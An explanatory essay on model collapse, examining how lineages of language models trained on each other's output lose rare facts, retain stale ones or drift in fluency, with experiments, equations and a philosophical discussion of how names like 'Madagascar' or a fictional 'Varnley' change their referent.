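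One prompt was about medieval masons and the design of parish church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about revival architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the team penalised repeated phrases to rule out repetition as the cause, perplexity doubled compared with the original setting.

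The experiment showed that a closed loop can do serious damage, but it did not isolate the loss caused by sampling. The model wrote its text by beam search, which kept the five most promising continuations at each step and so favoured probable text, much as a low temperature does. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so a model could lose information about Varnley's arches without a visible change in perplexity. Other experiments test particular facts directly.

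### Replacing, accumulating and mixing

In the harsher of the two settings, each generation's output replaced all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, where each generation trains on the original data plus the outputs of all earlier generations. They trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Replacing everything with a larger and larger synthetic set still made the models worse, though more slowly, so having more data does not fully explain the benefit of accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4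 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested whether successive models stay close to their starting text, whether or not people wrote that text.

They explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model learns how an output depends on *d* inputs. Each generation contributes *T* examples, with random noise of variance σ². Write *c* for the first model's error, σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). After *n* generations the expected error is

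replace: c × n

accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

When each generation's data replace the previous generation's, each generation adds its full share of noise to what it inherits. When the data accumulate, the *i*-th generation's data make up only 1/*i* of the total, so they contribute only 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first model's with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

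A bounded error can still be harmful. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces, and the error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

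Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, showed that error can stay bounded across a lineage of models without keeping old data, if each generation produces enough new text. They treat each generation's estimate as a step in a random walk, with larger samples making smaller steps. For unbiased estimates, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations. If it doubles every time, the final expected error in estimating a mean is only twice that of the first model. Biased estimates need even faster growth, because their steps tend to go in the same direction. This approach soon requires a great deal of computation, and it only preserves what the first model learned.

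Mixing in fresh natural data every round means a lineage can improve on its first model. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that cannot tell which examples are synthetic. In the simplest task, the learner estimates an average from all the data collected so far. If at most half of each round's data is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* rounds, the same rate as with purely natural data. Above half, it falls more slowly, as 1/*t*^(2(1−α)), where α is the synthetic share. At 90 per cent synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for purely natural data.

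When everything after the first round is synthetic, Amin and colleagues obtain the same factor of 1.64 as in the regression example. They also point out that a learner who used only the first round's data would do better, with a factor of 1. Accumulation in that case limits the harm from synthetic data but gains no benefit from it.

In classification, where a learner sorts cases into two groups, ordinary training can stop improving once more than half the new labels are synthetic. Other algorithms keep improving at any level of contamination as long as some natural labels keep arriving, although the proof ignores how much computation they need. The information is still in the mixture, but ordinary training fails to extract it. *Language Generation with Replay* finds a similar divide in a more abstract setting, where a generator sees examples from an unknown language mixed with its own past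 outputs and must learn to produce new valid examples. The mixing is harmless under the strictest definition of success, but under weaker definitions it can make otherwise achievable tasks impossible.

In practice, one model's outputs may train several others, and one model may learn from several sources. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) extends the theory to models that learn from each other. A model's error stays under control if that model and every model it learns from, directly or indirectly, can be traced back to a stable source, such as natural data. The connection can run through several other models. But in one of the paper's examples, a model with a stable source still collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own outputs. A stable source can also be an old model that nobody retrains, which keeps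 errors from growing but adds no new information about the world.

Researchers have not settled how much human data is enough. Seddik and colleagues conclude that there should be considerably less synthetic data than original data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that an earlier minimum was too low because it relied on ordinary geometric distance. When there are thousands of possible outcomes, that distance can be close to zero even between two distributions that have no outcome in common. Their own guarantee requires human data to outnumber synthetic data by far more than 30,000 to one if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 in 30,000 and the model generates text at a temperature of 1 or below. This ratio is sufficient for their proof, and smaller ones may work in practice. But it shows why preserving every rare outcome requires much more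 human data than keeping an average accurate.

### How much of the alarm is justified

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions of model collapse assume new training data replaces the old. In practice, they note, developers train each model on more data, filter it better and keep old text alongside the new. They therefore don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit.

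They also argue that changes of definition within a paper can mislead readers. An earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper defined collapse as losing rare cases or confusing different kinds of data. It then proved that, for bell curves, the expected distance from the original grows without limit, which happens because the mean wanders, not because rare cases disappear. In the language experiment, the error rose at first and then levelled off between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's. This counted as collapse because later models had begun to write text that the first would never have produced.

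The claim that a tiny amount of synthetic data is enough to cause collapse needs the same care. *Context Collapse*, a 2026 survey of the literature, summarises a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

This does not contradict the results on accumulation, because an error can stop falling and still stay bounded. Such an error counts as collapse under one definition but not under another.

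Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. When each generation only resamples the last one's output, the expected number of generations before all variety is gone is proportional to the number of data points times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

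That figure is reassuring about the corpus as a whole, but not about Varnley. The risk to a single fact depends on how many texts state it, and only three state the one about the arches. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect rare data to be lost, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. To their knowledge, nobody had yet connected the choice between replacing and accumulating to any definition not based on average error. The proofs that accumulation keeps the average error bounded therefore do not establish whether rare facts survive.

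### Where a closed chain of learners ends up

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out what replaces the information lost through sampling in an idealised chain of learners. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible hypothesis before the learner sees any data. It receives data from its predecessor, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners share the same prior, and any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, regardless of the data that started the chain.

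This happens because once one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, the next generation's do too. Suppose hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, and each produces data. Bayes' rule gives the probability that those data came from each hypothesis, so when the next generation picks hypotheses with these probabilities, it restores the original proportions.

Suppose every learner starts out 70 per cent confident that a village is on the east bank, and each text gives the wrong bank 5 per cent of the time. If the village is really on the west bank, the first learner has an 85 per cent chance of settling on "west". That chance falls to 50 per cent for the fifth learner and just over 30 per cent for the twentieth. If the village is on the east bank, the twentieth learner still settles on "west" about 30 per cent of the time. By then, the answers reflect the learners' initial assumption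 and carry almost no information about where the village is.

The result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If they always picked the most probable one, they would copy the text in this example, and the errors would push the lineage towards half east and half west. That end state differs from the prior but is just as independent of the world.

A language model has no explicit prior. The nearest equivalent is its bias towards some answers over others when the text leaves a question open, which comes from its design, training procedure and any starting weights. The theorem also assumes that each learner is trained only on its predecessors' output. It therefore describes the limit for a lineage cut off from the world and does not predict what happens when fresh data keep arriving.

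### Whether processing can add information

Training on synthetic data often makes models better, which seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, under which processing can never add information. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, so by the usual measures of information the program learned almost nothing.

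Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out everything that follows from the rules of chess at once. A real learner cannot, so working out the consequences gives it something new. They propose a measure called epiplexity, which depends on how much computing time the observer has. Among the programs *P* that run within the time limit, find the one that minimises

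|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where the first term is the length of the program in bits and the second is the expected number of bits needed to describe the data *X* with the program's help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second term is what still looks random to that observer.

They tested the measure on rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a fixed rule, comparing three equally short rules. Language models were trained to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. Under the first rule the pattern was simple, and the models soon learned all of it. Under the second they made no progress, because the result looked random to them. Only the third rule produced much that a model could learn. The models kept improving as they trained on it, and the measured epiplexity was high.

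This explains how synthetic data can help without violating the inequality. Rewriting an encyclopedia page can make its facts easier to learn, as the Yandex team's tests suggest, and a worked solution can show steps that a student could not have found on its own. But epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, not what that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues note that it doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

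How much processing helps therefore depends on the kind of fact. The truths of chess and mathematics follow from rules that a model may already have, so computation alone can reach them. Similarly, if the gazetteer lists the bridge as having five arches, each ten metres wide, a model can work out their total span. But the spring's name, the Cold Lady, does not follow from anything else in the entry, so computation cannot recover it once every text that contains it is gone.

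## Which facts a lineage of language models loses or keeps too long

Repeated sampling loses facts even if the world doesn't change, and exact copies go out of date when it does. Le describes both problems with one equation, which draws on research into how people pass on skills. Two anthropologists had modelled these problems in people. Joseph Henrich modelled skills that decline because most copies are worse than the original, and Alan Rogers modelled accurately copied behaviour that was right until the environment changed.

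### One equation for both kinds of loss

Take many facts of one kind, such as the number of pupils at each village school, and write *q* for the share that a generation has right. In the next generation the share is

qₜ₊₁ = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) qₜ

Here φ is the fresh supply, the probability that the fresh part of the new training text supplies the fact. It differs from the fresh fraction of the corpus, because a fact that people mention often can turn up even in a small fresh sample. If the fresh text doesn't supply the fact (probability 1 − φ), the new model depends on synthetic text. It then gets the fact right only if the previous generation had it right (*q*), the synthetic text passed it on (σ, the copying fidelity) and the fact hasn't changed since (1 − *u*, where *u* is the rate of change).

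Suppose φ is 0.3, σ is 0.8 and *u* is 0.1. Each generation then keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 of what its predecessor had right, and fresh text adds 0.3. A lineage that starts with everything right falls to 80 per cent, then 71, then 66. It settles where the share no longer changes from one generation to the next:

q = 0.3 + 0.504q, so q = 0.3 / 0.496 ≈ 0.60

If nothing in the world changed, the lineage would settle at 68 per cent. If the world changed but copying were perfect, it would settle at 81 per cent. Without fresh supply, the share falls to zero unless copying is perfect and nothing in the world changes.

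Le has a second equation for the share of stale answers, *z*, which is a good approximation when *u* is small:

zₜ₊₁ = (1 − φ) σ (u qₜ + zₜ)

An answer becomes stale when the synthetic text passes on a value that has just changed. It stays stale for as long as the copies carry it and no fresh text corrects it. In the example, the lineage settles with 60 per cent of the facts right, about 8 per cent stale and 32 per cent missing. Perfect copying would leave nothing missing, but 19 per cent of the answers would be stale. Better copying therefore produces more right answers and more stale ones.

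### Rare words in a world that stands still

Le first set the rate of change to zero and trained word-trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it. One set of lineages learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another from Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Le measured how many rare words, those outside a book's 1,000 most frequent, remained in the training text after 12 generations, relative to the first generation's text. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

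| Fresh share of each corpus | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, Melville | Rare words in the fresh part alone, Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | – |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 60% |

When 30 per cent of the text was fresh, the fresh part alone contained 40 per cent of Darwin's rare words. Another 35 per cent survived only in the copies.

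Le could predict these figures without a language model, by drawing words at random in proportion to their frequency in the previous corpus and adding the fresh sentences. This calculation has no adjustable numbers and was never off by more than three percentage points. For these simple models, the loss of rare words is the sampling loss that the theory describes. The sentences also got worse. One from the twelfth generation of the Darwin lineage reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

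When each generation trained on all earlier text as well as the new text, no rare words disappeared. This is useful evidence about rare items because the proofs about accumulation concern average error. But the result is based on counting words in the training text, and a word can appear there without the model having learned much about it.

Neural models lost either more or fewer rare words than the sampling calculation predicted. A small transformer that writes one letter at a time kept only 4 per cent of the rare words after six generations without fresh text, because it misspelled most of them in the first copy. OPT-125m, the model that Shumailov and colleagues used, kept 59 per cent of the rare words in its Wikipedia text after ten generations without fresh data, while the sampling calculation predicted 33 per cent. Every generation in this experiment started from OPT's original pretrained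 weights, which already encoded many of the words.

To test that explanation, Le used abstracts of language-technology papers written after OPT's pretraining. With 30 per cent fresh text, lineages that restarted each generation from the pretrained weights typically gave a rare word about 62 per cent of the probability it received from a lineage trained only on fresh text, compared with 81 per cent for frequent words. When each generation instead inherited its predecessor's weights, the figure for rare words was about 44 per cent and still falling. Restoring the pretrained weights protected rare words, and continued training on partly synthetic text gradually removed that protection.

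Replacing all the abstracts with newer ones in every generation made little difference. New writing introduces words that the copies lack, but it seldom makes the old words wrong. To study staleness, Le therefore needed facts that could become false.

### Two thousand people who move house

The second world contained 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, and the corpus gave their locations in short sentences such as "X lives in Y". The 200 most-mentioned people appeared hundreds of times in each corpus, the next 800 a few times, and the last 1,000 about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a probability Le set. Le trained OPT-125m for ten generations on a mixture of sentences about people's current cities and text from the previous generation. Le then asked each model where every person lived and counted an answer as stale if the person had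 lived there earlier but no longer did.

Some lineages restarted from OPT's pretrained weights in every generation, and others inherited the previous model's weights. With 30 per cent fresh text, the averages over generations 6 to 10 and three seeds were as follows, with stale answers in brackets:

| People who move per generation | Restart: right (stale) | Inherit: right (stale) | Only fresh text: right |
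|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 5% | 20% (2%) | 55% (5%) | 53% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 20% | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

Even when nobody moved, the restarting lineage learned about a third as many addresses as one trained only on fresh text. With 10 per cent fresh text it learned 11 per cent of them, and with 50 per cent it learned 32 per cent. Every lineage had some fresh text, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly one without any would lose the addresses.

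Inheriting weights helped here, although it had harmed rare words in the abstracts. OPT's pretraining had covered much English vocabulary but not the fictional people. Restarting from the pretrained weights therefore restored the vocabulary but discarded what earlier generations had learned about the people, except what those generations passed on in their text. A lineage that inherited its weights could add each generation's new addresses to those it had already learned.

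The same memory became a disadvantage when people moved. For each extra percentage point of people who moved, accuracy fell about four times as much in the inheriting lineages as in the restarting ones. When 40 per cent moved each time, the inheriting lineage gave a former address for 21 per cent of people and did worse than a lineage with no memory and only fresh text.

Some stale answers must be random errors that happen to name a former city. At that rate of moving, a person has lived in about three other cities by the eighth generation, so a random wrong answer would name one of them about 6 per cent of the time. The restarting lineage gave wrong answers for 88 per cent of people, so chance would account for five or six of its eight percentage points of stale answers. Chance would account for fewer than five of the inheriting lineage's 21 points. Most of the good evidence that models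 retain outdated facts therefore comes from the lineage that inherited its weights.

Le also tested the equations in the fact world by estimating φ and σ from restarting lineages in which nobody moved, then predicting the results at each rate of moving. For the people mentioned a few times per corpus, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for right answers and 1.5 for stale ones. The equations worked poorly for inheriting lineages, because weights that carry over are not a channel of copied text with a fixed fidelity. σ is also not a fixed property of a model, since it depends on how often the synthetic text mentions a fact, and adding fresh data changes how often that happens.

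A model can also retain an outdated fact that it no longer states. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They then replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models gave the new cure when asked for one, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they answered yes for both the old cure and the new one. The new training sentences included no statement that the old answer was false.

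Reports of real changes often leave out the same thing. For example, a council notice that the school has closed may not mention the 31 pupils. A model in this state might give the right answer itself but still approve another model's outdated answer.

### Fluent answers with wrong facts

Wrong facts in good prose are harder to notice than the garbled Darwin sentence. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, looked for a stage at which a lineage still writes well but has begun to get facts wrong. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion weights, on short blocks of Wikipedia text. The previous generation had written 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the material. They tested each generation on 100 exam questions in each of five subjects, including geography, history and world religions.

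With 25 or 50 per cent synthetic text, the model's accuracy fell, but its answers kept the right form. With only synthetic text, the answers soon became incoherent too. One question was about the motives of the Spanish in America. In the 25 per cent condition, the original model chose the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. The sixth-generation model chose "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936. In the fully synthetic condition, the fourth-generation model's reply included the phrase "a brutal and brutal spectacle".

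That question came with a historical passage, so the model may have misread the passage rather than forgotten the fact. In another example, the original model answered a question about ancient Indian religion incorrectly, but it answered correctly after one round of training. The reported averages are also hard to reconcile with the plot of the same experiment. They range from 0.41 to 0.72 in a comparison of question formats, but the plot shows accuracies below about 0.4. The experiment is better evidence that a model can stay fluent after its accuracy declines than of how large the gap between the two is.

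Keisha and colleagues also found that the subject of the training text mattered. When they selected Wikipedia passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 when they used general passages. A lineage may therefore preserve facts better in the subjects it keeps writing about.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion weights, to answer medical questions from a supplied research text. In one condition, each new generation learned from the previous generation's answers to 5,000 training questions. In the control condition, every generation learned from the same human answers. Many such experiments lack this control, which separates the effect of copied answers from the effect of repeated training.

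After four generations of the larger model, the two conditions had moved apart:

| Change from first to fourth generation, 3-billion-weight model | Copied answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the diseases named in the reference answer (scale 0 to 1) | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Diseases and chemicals in the answer that also appear in the supplied text | −24 points | +9 points |
| Average length of an answer | 42 to 60 words | 43 to 38 words |

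The smaller model showed the same pattern for diseases and chemicals, with smaller differences that went in the same direction for both seeds. The answers did not become more repetitive, partly because the settings prevented any three-token sequence from repeating within an answer. The second measure checks only whether a name appears in the supplied text. An answer may name a relevant disease that the text doesn't mention, or say something false about one that it does.

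The models in this experiment always had the research text as input, so they did not need to retain the five arches from training, as a lineage that learns about Varnley only from earlier models would. Their answers still drifted away from the text, because each generation had learned how to use a source from its predecessor's answers.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found much less damage to knowledge. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions and trained it on its own answers, right or wrong, for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate exam questions fell only from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but its confidence rose more. After a correction that matched the original model's confidence to its accuracy, the final model was overconfident by about five percentage points. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 87 to 80 per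 cent.

Most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, and most of the rest from a sampling setting that cut off unlikely words. In a single run without either, the variety of the model's answers stayed level for five rounds. Sumit and colleagues point out that training a model on exact samples of its own output should, on average, leave it unchanged. So if a lineage becomes more certain of its mistakes, the cause may be ordinary training choices rather than synthetic text itself.

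The exam questions did not overlap with the questions the model had practised on, and every round continued from the previous round's weights. The result shows that a model can retain knowledge that does not appear in its synthetic text for at least five rounds, but not that a new model could have learned that knowledge from the text. Keisha and colleagues also tested subjects that their training text did not specifically cover and found a larger decline. The two experiments used different models, texts and numbers of rounds, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

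### False statements a model learns from itself

A lineage can also acquire claims that were never true. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied how this happens within one model. Developers train models to write out their reasoning before answering, and usually reward only the final answer. Suppose the right answer to a question is Mount Everest. A model may write in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona, withdraw the claim, and answer correctly. The reward then makes the whole text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

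Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models in this way on 3,609 questions from each of two collections, one about stories and one about general knowledge. They had another model find false statements in reasoning that led to a right answer. They made each false statement an option in a multiple-choice question and counted how often the model picked it before and after the reward. For comparison, they used falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

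After training that rewarded certain falsehoods, models picked them 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with a rise of 0.17 points in the comparison group. Withdrawing a falsehood made almost no difference to how well models retained it. When "none of the above" was the right option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, probably because the training method gives more weight to a right answer when few attempts succeed. A second pass through the training questions did not remove the effect.

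A five-point increase is small for any one falsehood, but between 27 and 55 per cent of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a falsehood. The multiple-choice test measures recognition, and a model that picks Arizona from a list might not write it unprompted. But the probability of generating the false statements rose sharply after the reward, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to the test.

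The experiment followed single training runs and did not pass the outputs to a student. If a developer used such reasoning for distillation, the student would be trained on the claim about Arizona whether or not the teacher withdrew it. Le's equations cover only facts that were true at some point, so they would underestimate the errors in a lineage whose models also add their own.

### Common knowledge lasts longer

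Frequency best predicted which facts survived. In Le's static fact world, the restarting lineages' knowledge of the 200 most-mentioned people barely declined in ten generations. Frequency also matters for the forms of language. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of two models with about 7 billion weights each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Every generation started from the same pretrained model and learned from 50,000 passages its predecessor wrote.

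They tracked 50 kinds of sentence construction. In the LLaMA lineage, the rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of its original variety by the tenth generation, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Basic patterns, such as subject-verb-object, lasted about nine generations on average. Constructions that depend on context lasted about four. These include rhetorical questions and sentences that stress one part of what they state, such as "it was the bridge that flooded". The irregular past tense "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the very common "went" was still usually correct in the tenth.

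A lineage can sound competent while it loses facts, partly because ordinary sentences use the same few patterns thousands of times, whatever they are about, so even a small sample contains plenty of examples. Sentences about other villages don't help a model learn the number of arches in Varnley's bridge. But rare grammatical forms also disappeared within a few generations, and the generated Darwin sentence shows that a weak model can lose word order too.

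Tests of much larger models are consistent with the role of frequency, although they didn't involve a lineage. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for stock-market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the stock market, which people write about most, and worst on the lottery. They also did best on recent years. A model may therefore recall rarely recorded facts poorly even before another model is trained on its outputs.

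A common fact can still go out of date. The more pages say the school has 31 pupils, the more copies of the old number remain when it closes. Fresh text protects against a stale answer if it states the new value often enough.

### How far these experiments reach

Le's largest model had 125 million weights, and the medical study's had 3 billion. Leading models are far larger, and none of these experiments followed a lineage of models that size. The medical study used only two seeds, and Le's fact world used three. The largest losses also come from training only on the previous model's text, whereas developers keep human text in the mixture. When half the text was fresh, most of the rare words in Le's two books survived, but fresh text may be a much smaller share of what a model is trained on about an obscure village.

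The studies also measure different things. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, describe the experimental evidence as fragmented for this reason and are building a common set of tests. Researchers already cite some findings as general rules. For example, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) write in *SynthSentry* that fluency is the last thing a model loses, citing Keisha and colleagues. The small fine-tuning test in *SynthSentry* found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text, but that text was only one generation removed from its source, so the result is weak evidence about longer lineages.

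Synthetic text can improve a model's knowledge of obscure subjects if it is generated from documents about them. *AFCS* (2026) tests a method that generates training text from individual facts. On questions about the least-viewed subjects, models trained on this text scored higher than models trained on ordinary rephrasings, by nearly 6 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights and nearly 8 for one with 32 billion. On the most popular subjects, the methods performed about equally well.

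*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains models entirely on synthetic text based on 52,183 Wikipedia articles. When asked about 500 of the articles' subjects, these models made a higher proportion of supported statements than models of similar size trained on 10 to 140 times as much text. The test favoured them because its questions concerned the articles their training text was based on. But the result shows that a wholly synthetic corpus can still carry specific facts. If the gazetteer's entry on Varnley were among the source documents, the five arches and the Cold Lady could survive in such a corpus.

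## When copied errors change or empty what a name refers to

On Kripke's account, a name keeps its referent as long as each user takes it from an earlier user and means to use it for the same thing. Gareth Evans objected that everyone in a chain can do this and the name can still end up naming something else. His best-known example is "Madagascar", whose referent changed partly because of copying errors. This makes it a close precedent for a place name that passes through a lineage of models.

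### How Madagascar got its name

Marco Polo, the thirteenth-century Venetian traveller, described a place in East Africa from hearsay. According to *Notes on Marco Polo*, a commentary on his book, the description fits Mogadishu, on the mainland, and Polo probably spelled the name "Mogedascio". Copyists garbled it in stages. Different versions of the book have "Magastar", "Machdoscastar" and "Madeigascar", which the commentary calls "a name which never existed". Polo also called the place an island, possibly because the Arabic word for an island can also mean a peninsula.

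In the late fifteenth century, Martin Behaim put an island called Madagascar on his globe. *Notes on Marco Polo* recounts that by the mid-sixteenth century, the editor Ramusio was identifying Madagascar with a real island that Europeans called San Lorenzo. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) also places the decisive change in what the name referred to in the sixteenth century.

Nobody in this story decided to change what the name referred to. Evans's shorter version, in which Polo misunderstood some sailors, raises the same problem. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) sets out the problem as an argument against the causal-historical theory. An unbroken chain of users, all meaning to keep the reference, leads from today's "Madagascar" back to part of the mainland, so the theory implies that the name still refers to the mainland. But the name obviously refers to the island, so the theory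 is false. The misspellings don't affect the argument, because the theory allows a name's spelling to change.

### Evans's dominant source

Evans still thought that a name's referent depends on causes, but not in the way Kripke did. According to *Evans*, a University of Washington course handout on his 1973 paper, Kripke's causal connection runs from the original naming to today's use of the name, while Evans's runs from the thing itself to the body of information that people associate with the name. The name refers to the dominant source of that information. "Madagascar" names the island because the island is the main cause of what people now believe about Madagascar.

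Where a belief comes from is separate from whether it is true. If Varnley's school closes, the claim that it has 31 pupils becomes false, but the number still comes from the village. A model that has lost all its information about Varnley may guess correctly that it has a church, but that guess comes from training text about other villages.

Evans illustrated his theory with a young man nicknamed Turnip, who leaves his home town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the town's old people mistake him for Turnip. Younger people learn the name from them, and eventually the old people die. If the old people passed on nothing more about the young man, the hermit becomes the main source of what people believe about "Turnip", and the name comes to refer to the hermit. If they passed on enough about the young man, the name may still refer to him, and the younger people would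 then agree, on learning the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip.

On this theory, unlike Kripke's, losing enough information about a thing can change what its name refers to. A lineage of models that gets nearly everything about Varnley wrong could therefore stop referring to the village, depending on where its errors come from.

### How long the village remains the main source

Suppose that all the information about "Varnley" in the human pages comes from the village, and that each generation of models keeps 90 per cent of the information that still comes from there and replaces the rest with material from elsewhere. Without fresh text, the village's share after *k* generations is 0.9ᵏ, which is 53 per cent at the sixth generation and 48 per cent at the seventh.

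Fresh text about the village slows the decline and eventually stops it. If nothing in the world changes and 10 per cent of the text is fresh, Le's recursion gives a final share of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 53 per cent.

| Fresh share of the text about Varnley | Village's share falls below half | Village's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7th generation | 0% |
| 5% | 10th generation | 34% |
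| 10% | Never | 53% |

The break-even point is when fresh text makes up one part in eleven, or about 9 per cent, of the text about Varnley, not of the whole corpus.

The calculation assumes that something else replaces whatever is lost. An omission alone makes a name less informative but doesn't give it a new source. If a model leaves out the Cold Lady, its output contains less about Varnley, but what remains may still all come from the village.

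The name may still refer to the village even when less than half of the information attached to it comes from there, because the village can remain the largest single source. Suppose one model guesses that the bridge has three arches because many bridges do, and another gives the school 60 pupils because that is a common size. These errors come from thousands of places, each contributing little. They make the text less accurate, but they don't make any other place a candidate for the name's referent.

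Confusing Varnley with Varnleigh is different, because one mistake about the name can bring in the town's population, its market hall and its railway station together. Suppose a fixed proportion of all the replacement material comes from Varnleigh and the rest is scattered. Without fresh text, the town overtakes the village as follows:

| Replacement material that comes from Varnleigh | Varnleigh becomes the larger source |
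|---|---|
| All of it | 7th generation |
| Half | 11th generation |
| A tenth | 23rd generation |
| A hundredth | 44th generation |

The town never overtakes the village when 10 per cent of the text is fresh. At 5 per cent, the town overtakes only if it supplies more than about 53 per cent of the replacement material. That could become more likely if laboratories share a collection of synthetic text, because one confused page could affect several model lineages in the same way.

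In the last row of the table, the village and the town each supply only about 1 per cent of the text when one overtakes the other, so it would be odd to call either dominant. On Evans's theory, the name might by then have no referent. He left "dominant" vague, so the calculation can't show exactly when this happens. A simple count also treats every statement as equally important, although "a village on the east bank" may matter more than any number of details about a market hall.

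### Whether copied text can move a name by itself

The philosopher Michael Devitt defended the causal theory by making reference depend less on the original naming. That past event can't change, so a theory that relies on it alone can't explain how a name's referent changes. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, says that people typically ground a name in its bearer many times, whenever they perceive the bearer and use the name for it. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, adds that reference changes when the pattern of these groundings changes.

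Michaelson illustrates this with a simplified history in which a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, reaches the island around 1500. His map shows an island labelled "Madagascar" in roughly that position, so he calls the island he sees Madagascar. His use of the name comes partly from the old practice and partly from what he sees. If enough people use the name for what they see there, it comes to refer to the island.

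A model that only processes text perceives neither the village nor the town, so the pages it writes about "Varnley" add uses of the name but no groundings. On Devitt's theory, even ten thousand pages describing a market hall in Varnley wouldn't by themselves make the name refer to the town. But they could lead people to visit the town and call it Varnley, as the old maps did. If enough visitors did so, the name would come to refer to the town.

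On Evans's theory, the name can shift to the town sooner, at least among people who know "Varnley" only from those pages. His Turnip example suggests a test. Suppose a reader takes the bus to Varnley to see the market hall and finds a small village without one. The reader would probably conclude that the page was wrong about Varnley, not that it was right about somewhere else. As long as readers would respond this way, we have good reason to think the name still refers to the village, even if most of what they have read comes from the town.

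Michaelson objects that both theories require something like a vote, in which older uses of a name count against newer ones and nobody knows how much weight to give each. He proposes that a mistaken use can turn out, in light of later events, to have been an unintended naming, just as a singer's improvisation can turn out to have been the start of a new style. On this view, a visitor who calls the town "Varnley" has either made a slip or started a new practice, depending on whether others follow. This avoids the vote, but Michaelson admits that it doesn't settle when the old practice ends.

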